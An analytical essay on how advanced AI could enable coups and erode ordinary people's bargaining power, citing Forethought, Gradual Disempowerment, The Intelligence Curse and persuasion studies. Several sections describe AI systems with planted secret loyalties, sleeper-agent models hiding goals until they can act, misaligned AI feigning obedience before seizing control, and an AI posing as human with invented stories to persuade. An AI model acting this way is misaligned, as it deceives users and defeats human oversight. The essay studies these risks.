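### Three ways around other people's consent

Forethought identifies three risk factors, and each gets around human refusal differently.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader even when the law or the institution requires otherwise. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law, but they see three reasons it might happen anyway. First, heads of state already have formal authority over the armed forces and can use it to demand that the machines obey them. Second, it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order of disputed legality, and today's military systems avoid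 the problem by leaving legal judgement to their human operators. Third, in a crisis, a government may deploy first and settle the details later. They imagine a robot force whose designers trained it to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. Davidson believes a robot army that answers only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

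A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests while appearing to serve the user. The leaders of AI companies are the most likely to plant one, since they control training. If AI systems take over the work of building their successors, a loyalty planted once could pass from each generation to the next without anyone else knowing. As evidence that this is more than speculation, Forethought cites "sleeper agents", experimental models that researchers trained to hide their true goals until they could act on them. Those researchers knew what they had planted, however. Unlike a president who openly demands loyal AI, a plotter would have to deceive people who were looking for a hidden loyalty. Davidson thinks that would have been very hard in 2025, because models behaved erratically, companies kept records of their training data, and a test invented five years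 later could expose an old model whose weights still existed.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI systems that are superhuman at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers, and everyone else has weaker ones. This does not require the state to use AI. It could happen if one company pulls ahead of the others, or if access narrows within a company. Many employees now work with the most capable models, with few of the restrictions that customers face. If AI replaced those employees, only senior managers might still have access. Forethought noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

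These factors can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him can have them build secret loyalties into AI systems. A head of state with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems past the legislature. Secretly loyal systems can use their full capabilities for the person they secretly serve while giving everyone else slightly worse advice.

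Companies have rarely overthrown governments, though exceptions include an American fruit company that was behind a coup in a much poorer country. Filan asked why arms manufacturers never use their own fighter planes to take power. Davidson knew of no such case and gave two explanations. First, the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are loyal to the state. Second, several firms supply any large army, so they would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If every supplier used the same company's AI to design its products, that company might not need the suppliers to conspire with it.

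### Five to fifty billion workers

The number of copies an AI project could run gives a rough measure of how much human cooperation AI could replace. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could do the work of roughly five people, because it can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800. Together, the copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, or up to about six times the world's population.

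The estimate assumes that AI will need no more operations than a human brain to do the same work. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but Forethought gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. In a footnote, it applies that full range and gets 5 million to 50 billion workers. The better-known range of 5 billion to 50 billion therefore covers only the top tenfold of a ten-thousandfold spread.

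Both ends of the wider range imply the same total, about 10²³ operations per second for the whole project (10 billion copies at 10¹³ each, or 1 million at 10¹⁷). If B is the number of operations per second in a brain, and k is how many times more operations the AI needs for the same work, then

workers = 5 × 10²³ / (B × k).

Forethought sets k at 1. If AI turns out ten times less efficient than the brain, every result falls to a tenth.

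| Operations per second to match one person (B × k) | Copies | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The last row combines the highest estimate for the brain with an AI a hundred times less efficient. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Five million tireless experts would be fewer than the world's researchers, but they would still equal the workforce of nearly forty Manhattan Projects under one management. Fifty thousand would be less than half the workforce of one Manhattan Project.

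The supply of chips is much easier to predict than efficiency or the range of work the copies could do. An H100 performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total corresponds to about 100 million H100s. That is some 60 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI could reach it by the end of 2030 if its computing power grew 2.3-fold each year, well below its recent fourfold growth. A workforce that fails at one essential step still needs people for that step. Soldiering and manual labour also require robots, and Forethought agrees that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

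### Whether armies will automate in time

Forethought accepts that armed forces buy cautiously and that generals have reason to distrust weapons that make their own decisions, but it expects competition between countries to overcome this caution. If AI researchers speed up weapons development, a country that hesitates risks falling behind its rivals, and a coup may seem a remote danger compared with losing a war.

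The whole army would not have to be automated, either. Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of military AI systems to obey the plotter, provided the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's logic, but it applies imperfectly to machines. Soldiers stand aside because each is guessing what the others will do, while whether machines stand aside would depend on what their designers had decided beforehand. A small force could win more reliably than ever if the designers chose inaction, but a convincing announcement of victory might achieve nothing if they built the systems to resist unlawful orders. How machines behave in a crisis may therefore matter more than their share of the army.

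Davidson himself points out that an automated army would have hundreds of specialised systems in different kinds of equipment, rather than identical robot soldiers running one company's model. Contractors and security officers, already alert to Chinese infiltration, would inspect these systems, so secretly gaining control of all of them might be impossible. This is a strong objection to the idea of a coup by a company, but a much weaker one to a coup by a president, who can openly demand obedience, one system at a time.

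Even if militaries automate slowly, a small group could still gain power gradually. Civil service AI loyal to that group could extend surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents without autonomous weapons.

### How far persuasion and strategy could go

Exclusive access to advanced AI matters less if intelligence beyond the human level adds little in politics. Perhaps even an adviser of unlimited intelligence would be unable to persuade a hostile parliament, because people have fixed interests and events are too chaotic to plan.

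Davidson was surprised by how well AI already persuaded people in 2025. In the study he remembered best, University of Zurich researchers had AI post arguments in an online forum where members invite others to change their minds. As he recalled, the AI scored near the top percentile of human commenters. It also invented emotional personal stories, and the forum's rules forbade AI from posing as human, so Filan understood that the researchers would not publish the work. The study is weak evidence that AI could help a group seize a state, because it is unpublished, Davidson was describing it from memory, and it only tested persuasion among strangers on a forum.

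He was less confident about strategy. Developers can train a model to write code or prove theorems because software can check the answer immediately. A political manoeuvre may take years to play out, and even then people disagree about what caused the result, so he expected strategic skill to arrive later. Forethought says it is unclear how large an advantage AI would have in such work.

If AI can't become much better than people at political strategy, the argument based on superhuman advice would be weaker. The concern about singular loyalty would remain, because a president whose machines all obey him doesn't need a brilliant plan. So would the concerns about weapons design and computer intrusion, where success depends more on physics and software than on anyone's consent.

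### Rivals, agencies and the law

If several developers have equally good AI, each can expose or resist the others, and so can a legislature, court or opposition party that uses their products. Forethought accepts that broad access would make a coup hard but argues that access may narrow, because training costs are rising, automated research could let one developer pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the developers into one national project. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. If that happened, a competitor four months behind would have the equivalent of GPT-2 against a rival with ChatGPT.

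Forethought also lists evidence against a shift towards fewer developers. It counted four groups training models at the highest cost between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. Imitating models cheaply has also become easier, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with R1. Forethought judged these trends weaker than the forces pushing towards fewer developers. The short leads since 2024 suggest that the trends have held up better than it expected, but the mechanism it worries about most, fully automated research, has not been tested.

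Rival companies would be better at checking one another than at checking a president. A president can make the same demand of every supplier, and a company that refuses may lose the contract to one that doesn't. A competitor also can't install its own software on the army's robots. Its AI can advise the opposition, but that doesn't give the opposition legal power to command anything.

The best reason to expect institutions to adapt is that nearly everyone who is powerful now would lose from somebody else's coup. 80,000 Hours sees this as grounds for optimism but warns that rapid change and deliberate deception could keep people from seeing what was happening until it was too late. Fear of a coup can also concentrate power, because a leader who believes that opponents might use AI to take over has a motive to put his own allies in charge of the developers first.

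Even willing legislators would face a new problem. If the president and the courts give the army opposite orders, human officers can decide what to do at the time. If AI systems replace those officers, someone has to specify beforehand what the systems will do, or leave it to chance. Strict obedience to the law is not obviously the right answer. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and Davidson admitted that systems faithful to today's rules might lock in too much.

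Existing law assumes that soldiers are human. This gap is the best evidence that legal checks will lag behind military automation, but it doesn't show that legislatures will leave the gap open. Legislators will have more time to close it if armies automate slowly, so people who doubt that machines will soon replace soldiers also have less reason to be pessimistic about the law.

### If the AI does not obey

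AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. A misaligned AI might thwart a coup by refusing to obey the person leading it. Forethought says few people would attempt a coup with a system they knew to be unreliable. But a misaligned system could behave as intended until it had enough power to pursue its own goals. A president who believed it was loyal might give it control of the army, carry out his coup, and later lose control of the country to it. Hidden misalignment therefore affects who ends up ruling more than whether the coup happens.

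Filan argued that a company executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model would know that models can hide their goals, and should wonder whether this one was hiding another. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that might deter someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson replied that a model able to deceive is not necessarily inclined to, and that a company that had already judged its model safe enough to sell would see little new reason for alarm. He conceded that a plotter would have to push the model into the armed forces faster than a careful company would, and a plotter who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that.

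Human and AI takeovers share so many steps that they may not be separate risks. Both need highly capable AI, wide deployment in government and the armed forces, and overseers who can't see what the systems are doing. Some people who fear AI more than dictators think a human takeover could be worth accepting if it prevented an AI one. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future and a human takeover only a tenth of it. If the race between AI developers carried more than a 10% chance of an AI takeover, a coup that ended the race would reduce the expected loss.

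A successful coup would be evidence that the AI's developers had made it obedient, because a person can rule through AI only if it gives him the power it has seized. The arithmetic leaves out this evidence. If the AI was obedient, an AI takeover was unlikely to begin with, and the dictator would mostly be replacing a future in which nobody seized power.

If a leader stays in office after an AI-assisted coup, that is weaker evidence that the AI is obedient the more likely a misaligned AI would be to keep him as a figurehead. Suppose there was a 30% chance before the coup that the AI was misaligned, and that an obedient AI would always leave him in office. If a misaligned AI would do so one time in ten, his staying in office lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If it would do so half the time, the chance is still 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. A coup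 in one country also would not end a close race with another.

A policy that reduces the risk from misaligned AI can make it easier for a small group to seize power. For example, merging all developers into a single national project might slow the AI race and make the models harder to steal, but it would also leave a would-be ruler with only one organisation to capture. Forethought recommends against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

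### Putting a number on it

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". The introduction to another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives 10% over the next 30 years. Davidson thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will build superhuman AI, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that some executives will use it to gain influence. He believes Elon Musk was already using AI to gain influence by having the chatbot Grok altered to promote political views Musk likes.

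Davidson is more doubtful about two further steps. Somebody would have to do something as flagrant as planting a secret loyalty before safeguards were in place, and the scheme would have to work. He suggested a 40% chance for each step, or 16% for both. He added that companies and presidents are separate routes and that one should perhaps add their chances. If the two routes were independent and each had a 16% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. If each step had a 20% chance instead, the total would be 4% for one route and about 8% for two. No data yet support one set of inputs over the other.

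He thinks the danger is greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the executive has already removed most of the checks on its power. AI could free the ruler there from having to keep the loyalty of generals and officials. "Coup" is an odd word for this, because the ruler would already be in power.

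## How automation could weaken the bargaining power of everyone else

A ruler whose machines do the work of generals and officials may also stop needing taxpayers. People can lose influence over companies and governments without anyone plotting against them. Firms buy whatever does the job most cheaply, governments tax whoever has the money, and over time fewer decisions depend on what ordinary people will tolerate.

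### What people can withhold

Workers have bargaining power because they can strike or leave. If a warehouse's staff walk out and nobody can replace them, the owner loses everything the warehouse would have earned. If machines can do the same work for slightly more than the staff cost, the owner loses only the difference. Workers can therefore lose bargaining power while they still have their jobs, because the owner only needs to be able to replace them.

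Taxpayers matter to a government because their earnings fund it and because it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. If profits from AI replaced wages as the main source of revenue, the government would lose less when its citizens became poorer, emigrated or refused to pay.

Consumers influence companies through what they buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at around 70% of US output, and most consumers get the money by working. If automation reduced their wages, they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to fear a boycott.

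People who lose their jobs to automation would still have the vote, but they could have less power to defend it. Today, a government that cancels an election risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. Automation could weaken all three threats, because AI might replace soldiers and officials as well as other workers. Only courts, custom and the conscience of people in office would then protect the vote. How worrying this is depends on how much democracy relies on people's economic usefulness.

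### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that people's bargaining power depends heavily on the need for their work. In their view, governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley firms gave engineers high salaries, free meals and a laundry service because the engineers could take their skills to a competitor. Drago and Laine argue that the financial motive disappears once AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person, and they call this loss of motive the intelligence curse.

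Suppose a government spends 10 on education, which raises output by 40 over the pupils' working lives. A 30% tax on the extra output returns 12, so the spending pays for itself with 2 to spare. If automation halves the gain in output to 20, the tax returns only 6 and the government loses 4. The tax stops covering the cost once the gain falls by more than one sixth, to below 33.3.

Education would still be worth having, because the country would gain 20 from spending 10. But the treasury would no longer recover what it spent, so the spending would depend on votes or conscience. The government could break even by raising the tax to 50%, if taxpayers accepted it. If AI made educated people more productive instead of replacing them, the gain could rise above 40, which would strengthen the government's financial motive.

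The example leaves out how much democracies already spend without expecting a return. Pensions and care for the dying bring in almost no future tax, yet governments pay for both because voters insist. This suggests that votes alone can sustain a good deal of spending. But these countries still need the work of pensioners' children, and no country has yet shown how much spending votes would sustain if it didn't need its citizens' work.

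### What oil money does to governments

Governments that live on oil revenue come closest to a test of how rulers treat people when they depend little on their work. Political scientists call these governments rentier states because they get their money from owning something scarce rather than from taxing what citizens produce. Such a government can pay its police without a productive population, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to its citizens. The resource curse is the claim that natural wealth harms a country's government and economy in this way.

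Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, because rulers who face a credible one buy people off with public services. Oil money therefore allows a ruler to neglect his people without forcing him to. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones, and they note that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it when the threat passes.

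The statistical evidence is disputed. Early studies mostly compared oil-rich countries with others and found the oil-rich ones less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these countries differ in lasting ways unrelated to oil. They followed each country over a long period and did not find that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on their resources. Many of their tests even suggested a "resource blessing". Other political scientists reran the models on the same data and still found some support for the resource curse. By the mid-2010s there was robust evidence that petroleum helps existing authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

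Norway is the standard counterexample. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and has remained one of the world's healthiest democracies. But when it found oil, it had already been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. Drago and Laine conclude in *The Intelligence Curse* that good institutions can break the curse if they are there first. One commenter replied that Norway differs in too many ways from Congo, their example of failure, for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of the two-country comparison, but a study of 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015 offers broader support. It found that oil and mineral wealth was associated with a weaker capacity to collect taxes, except where institutions limited the power of the executive.

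The record of oil states suggests that unearned revenue protects rulers who already answer to nobody, and that established checks can survive it. This is fairly reassuring for democracies, but the comparison may understate the effect of AI. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and wells, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. A government funded by AI might face neither limit. Oil states also own their wells, whereas most governments outside the United States and China have no leading AI company to tax. Their citizens' wages could shrink without any new revenue to replace them.

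### When the powerful lose control as well

Kulveit and his co-authors have a similar worry for a different reason. They call a social system aligned if it broadly produces what people want. People keep it aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the system can't run without their labour and thought. The implicit part is easy to overlook because no economy, culture or state has ever run without people. As AI replaces people in all three, these systems could gradually stop producing what people want, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

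In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect power to go to the owners of AI and the governments that tax them, who remain human "at least for a while". In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think it could pass to AI systems at everyone's expense, including the owners'. Competition rewards giving up control, since a chief executive who insists on reviewing each decision loses business to one who lets software decide. A court or parliament would know whom to summon in the first scenario, but in the second, the people it summoned might no longer be making the decisions.

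People could grow richer while a shrinking share of the economy responds to them, which Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. It is much easier to imagine relative disempowerment coming about through small, popular steps, and many people might welcome it. Whether it is bad at all depends on Pettit's question of whether people with a kind master are still unfree.

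In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, but real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, such as strikes, new parties, bans and changes of fashion. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. The expectation of mass automation could therefore set off a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the automation arrives.

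This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people lose power steadily, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and his co-authors considered resistance, and argue that companies would spend their growing profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If Jedlička is right about timing, though, the fight would come while workers could still put pressure on companies by withholding their labor.

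### What the economic figures can show

Kulveit and his co-authors cite figures that put labour's share of US output near 60% for more than a century. Electricity, tractors and computers all spread during that period, which suggests that earlier automation created about as much paid work as it destroyed. This doesn't settle whether AI will do the same, because AI might also be able to do the new jobs, which none of those machines could.

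For public revenue, Drago and Laine propose watching taxes on companies. In 2022, these supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Most of the rest came from people's incomes, payrolls and purchases. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country whose company taxes approached those levels would start to resemble a rentier state, although Norway shows that a high share alone doesn't determine how a government behaves.

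Healthy wages and employment would be only weak evidence against the argument. In one simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first because people move to tasks that machines can't do, and each hour of that work becomes more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. National employment figures can also hide early changes. If firms expect to automate a profession, they may stop training beginners while keeping experienced staff, and young people may stop studying for it. Data on hiring by age and occupation would show this sooner than the overall unemployment rate.

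### Who does the persuading

People who have lost economic leverage can still organise if they can find out what is happening and agree on what to do. AI could affect both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the main design, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

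| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed by 4.1 points, and drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages to human length. At full speed, it wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54 and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

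Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave just under 7 pence more.

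Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans was no longer detectable. There was no lasting effect on donations. Participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, and few voters would do that unpaid for a stranger's campaign. These results make it unlikely that a single chat could swing an election. They suggest that frequent contact matters more, and the companies with the most frequent contact are those whose chatbots people already consult every week.

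Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments may get more persuasive systems than their opponents. Even if everyone has the same system, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for. The second is harder to notice because a chatbot's advice differs from user to user and each sees only their own conversation, whereas a newspaper's readers all see the same slant and a rival can point to it. For example, if workers' assistants all gently discouraged a strike, each worker might conclude that their colleagues had lost interest.

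### How experts rate the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The experts rated the severity of the centralisation of power at 3.47 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the three top-rated risks at 3.49. They estimated an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When asked for their three greatest worries, 23.5% of the experts included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

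The 18% is less alarming than it sounds, because a loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. That is about a tenth of what the industry is expected to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026 alone. More than a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy also counted, so different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. The risk category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without any change in who holds power. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and some had put themselves forward for the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The study is less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is than for showing that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power as seriously as cyberattacks.

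In its other ratings, the experts judged AI users and the general public the most exposed to AI's risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for preventing them. These ratings fit the argument about leverage, because users and the public have the strongest reason to act but are the least able to.

### How people could keep some leverage

If automation shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, people could replace lost wages by owning a share of the machines. Suppose labour's share of output fell from 60% to 30%, and the owners of capital received the other 70%. To replace their lost wages, the affected households would need three sevenths of all capital income, before taxes. That is a large transfer, but a country can hold wealth on this scale for its citizens, as Norway does through its sovereign wealth fund.

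Income from shares doesn't by itself give people leverage, however. Ordinary shareholders in Meta receive dividends but can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, and citizens whose shares are held in a state fund depend on the state to pay them. Shares protect their owners only while courts enforce property rights. Broad ownership would protect people better if they held votes along with the income, and if the rich relied on the same property laws as everyone else.

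Voters could also redistribute the gains through taxes. But they have the most leverage while their work still supplies most of the revenue, when the danger seems remote and few will vote to pay for protection against it. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI heavily may fall behind others. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that people who live on government payments depend on the state instead of employers. A constitutional right to the payments would be safer than a yearly budget decision, because a government would have to break the law openly to stop them.

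Some jobs may stay human because customers prefer a person, as most parents would for their children's teacher. Drago and Laine answer that this preference matters little if nobody has a reason to fund the school. Their answer works for schools that a government funds because it wants future taxpayers, but it is weaker for services that people pay for themselves. People in a few indispensable jobs could even have more power than workers have now, as a strike by air traffic controllers shows. But they would be a small group, and they might use that power only for themselves.

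Drago and Laine's remedy in *The Intelligence Curse* is to develop technologies that keep people relevant, which requires developers to build AI that makes workers more valuable. AI could also help people organise. Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that it could give a small charity or tenants' group the persuasive writing and research that only large organisations can afford today. The benefit depends on who controls the tool. A union that plans a strike with a company's chatbot has to trust the company not to shape the advice or read the plans. The union could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it could get the chips and accept a model some months behind the best.

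## How those with power shape which AI gets built

Unions and tenants' groups can choose only among AI systems that somebody has already paid to develop. The people who fund and run AI developers therefore affect everyone else's bargaining power long before a system goes on sale. It is less clear how freely those people can choose which systems to build.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote *Power and Progress*, and the labour economist David Autor believe that AI could still develop in several ways. In their 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, they wrote that "nothing about the path of this (or any) technology is inevitable." The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, takes the same view. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, points out in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that in almost 70 years "AI" has meant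 expert systems, robotics, neural networks and now very large models. This history shows that researchers have pursued several kinds of AI, but not that the neglected kinds would work as well today.

### Inventing for whoever pays

Economists long treated new technology as something that arrived from outside the economy. In "Directed Technical Change" (2002), Acemoglu assumed that inventors choose what to invent according to profit. An inventor might make tools for graduates or for other workers. The tools earn more if their users' output sells at a high price, which favours inventing for the scarcer group, and if they have many users, which favours the larger group.

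Which effect wins depends on how easily employers can replace one group with the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If H is the number of graduates and L the number of other workers, then for a given state of technology

relative profit from inventing for graduates ∝ (H/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

With σ at 2, doubling the ratio of graduates to other workers raises the relative profit by about 41%. With σ at 0.5, the same doubling cuts it in half. Acemoglu used this reasoning to explain why American graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' pay in the 1980s, even though there were more graduates than ever. He argued that the larger market for tools suited to graduates had led companies to invent more of those tools.

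The same logic applies to automation. High wages make it more profitable to invent machines that replace workers, and so does taxing employers more for hiring people than for buying software.

Nobody in this model has any power, however, because every inventor would respond to prices in the same way. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) notes that few economic models include collective bargaining or other institutions, despite their importance. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises economists for treating the direction of technology as one large choice driven by prices or policy, and for seldom looking at the publication norms, leaderboards and tests that guide AI researchers from day to day.

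### The handloom weavers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people who control money and institutions choose technologies that suit them, and often persuade everyone else that the choice serves the common good. The British cotton industry is one of their main examples.

In the late eighteenth century, the spinning jenny and the water frame let fewer workers spin far more yarn. Yarn became cheap, people bought more cloth, and manufacturers needed more weavers. Then factories took over weaving too, and after 1815 they quickly destroyed the small workshops. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The mills did not need weavers' skills and mainly hired unmarried women and indentured children, for work that required nimble fingers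 and a high tolerance for discomfort. Pay recovered only after railways, new kinds of manufacturing and office work created skilled jobs that had not existed before.

The weavers had few ways to resist. Most could not vote, Parliament banned trade unions until 1824, and in 1812 it made breaking stocking frames punishable by death. Mill owners therefore did not have to bargain with anybody over which machines to buy or how people would work with them.

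In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen explained the machines differently. He argued that wages were high in Britain and coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves sooner there than in France. If he is right, kinder mill owners would have bought the same machines. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since disputed this for spinning, because they found that hand spinners earned very little before the machines arrived. Why people invented the machines remains an open question. Power better explains what happened inside the mills, including the employment of children, which the price of coal did not require.

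### Two projects

A profitable choice can be the wrong one for society. For example, a firm might be able to afford only one of two AI projects. The first would automate the work of some of its workers and replace them, and the second would give workers new tasks that people could not do before.

| Project | Firm's profit | Effect on workers | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 100 | −10 | 90 |
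| New tasks | 80 | +60 | 140 |

The firm builds the automation project because it earns 20 more, and society misses out on 50. The workers' loss of 10 is an external cost, meaning harm that a decision does to people other than the one who makes it.

The textbook remedy for an external cost is a tax equal to the harm. That fails here because a tax of 10 leaves the firm with 90 from automation, still more than the 80 from the new-task tool. The larger distortion is that the firm gets nothing for the 60 that workers would gain from new tasks. To change the firm's decision, a government must tax automation by more than 20 or subsidise the new-task tool by more than 20. The subsidy costs taxpayers money, but unlike a flat tax of 21, it would not stop an automation project that earned 15 and harmed nobody.

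The workers could also pay the firm to choose the new-task tool. That tool leaves them 70 better off and the firm 20 worse off, so both sides could gain from a deal. If the workers accepted 35 less in wages, the firm would earn 115 and they would still gain 35. In practice, the people who would get the new jobs may not be the ones who would lose the old ones, and once the firm has built the tool, its workers could demand the 35 back. A union can make a promise not to do so more believable, but it can also deter the firm from building the tool. If managers expect an indispensable workforce to demand 15 of the firm's 80, they will compare 100 from the other tool with 65 from this one.

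Past choices change these figures. Suppose each project leaves behind data, code and experienced staff that add 15 to the profit of the next project of the same kind. After two rounds of automation, a third automation project would earn 130, against 80 for a first new-task tool. A government that intervened at the start would have paid slightly more than 20 in the first round, slightly more than 5 in the second, and nothing after that, because a third new-task tool would earn 110, more than the 100 from a first automation project. If the government waits until the third round, it has to pay about 50, 35, 20 and 5 over four rounds, or 110 in total.

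A technology can look like the best available because nobody invested in the alternative. By the fifth round, automation earns 160 and is worth 150 to society, while a first new-task tool would be worth 140 to society. An official who compared the two at that point would correctly choose automation. But a firm that had built new-task tools from the beginning would by then be producing 200 for society.

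A firm of any size with the same figures would also automate, but a corner shop's decision would affect only its own staff. Concentration matters because a frontier developer's decision determines which tools thousands of other employers can buy.

### The case for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a good wage only if someone needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

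Under this definition, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic networks did this for electricians, who had to learn to plan and install them. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Most technology that people praise as helpful does not meet the definition. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, and a lighter model improves the tool, but faster work can lower the price of the job and leave the electrician no richer. A robot that lays cable makes the skill worthless. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that used to require a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse, so the technician gains and the others may lose.

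In some parts of the economy, new tasks have not kept pace with automation. Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Its share of national income fell less, from 58% to 52%.

Who deploys a tool can matter more than how it works. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest, suggests products and techniques and checks finished work by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools are technically similar, and say they differ in intention. They say they can't tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance.

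They argue that companies build too little pro-worker AI, partly because employers have goals other than maximizing output. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to reduce their dependence on it. Even without a union, some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm can't easily replace them. Suppose a hit product brings in 100 and those workers receive 40. A machine that cut the total to 90 but let the firm pay them only 20 would raise the shareholders' part from 60 to 70. The firm would buy the machine even though it made the business less productive. There is evidence that firms target the tasks these workers do for automation.

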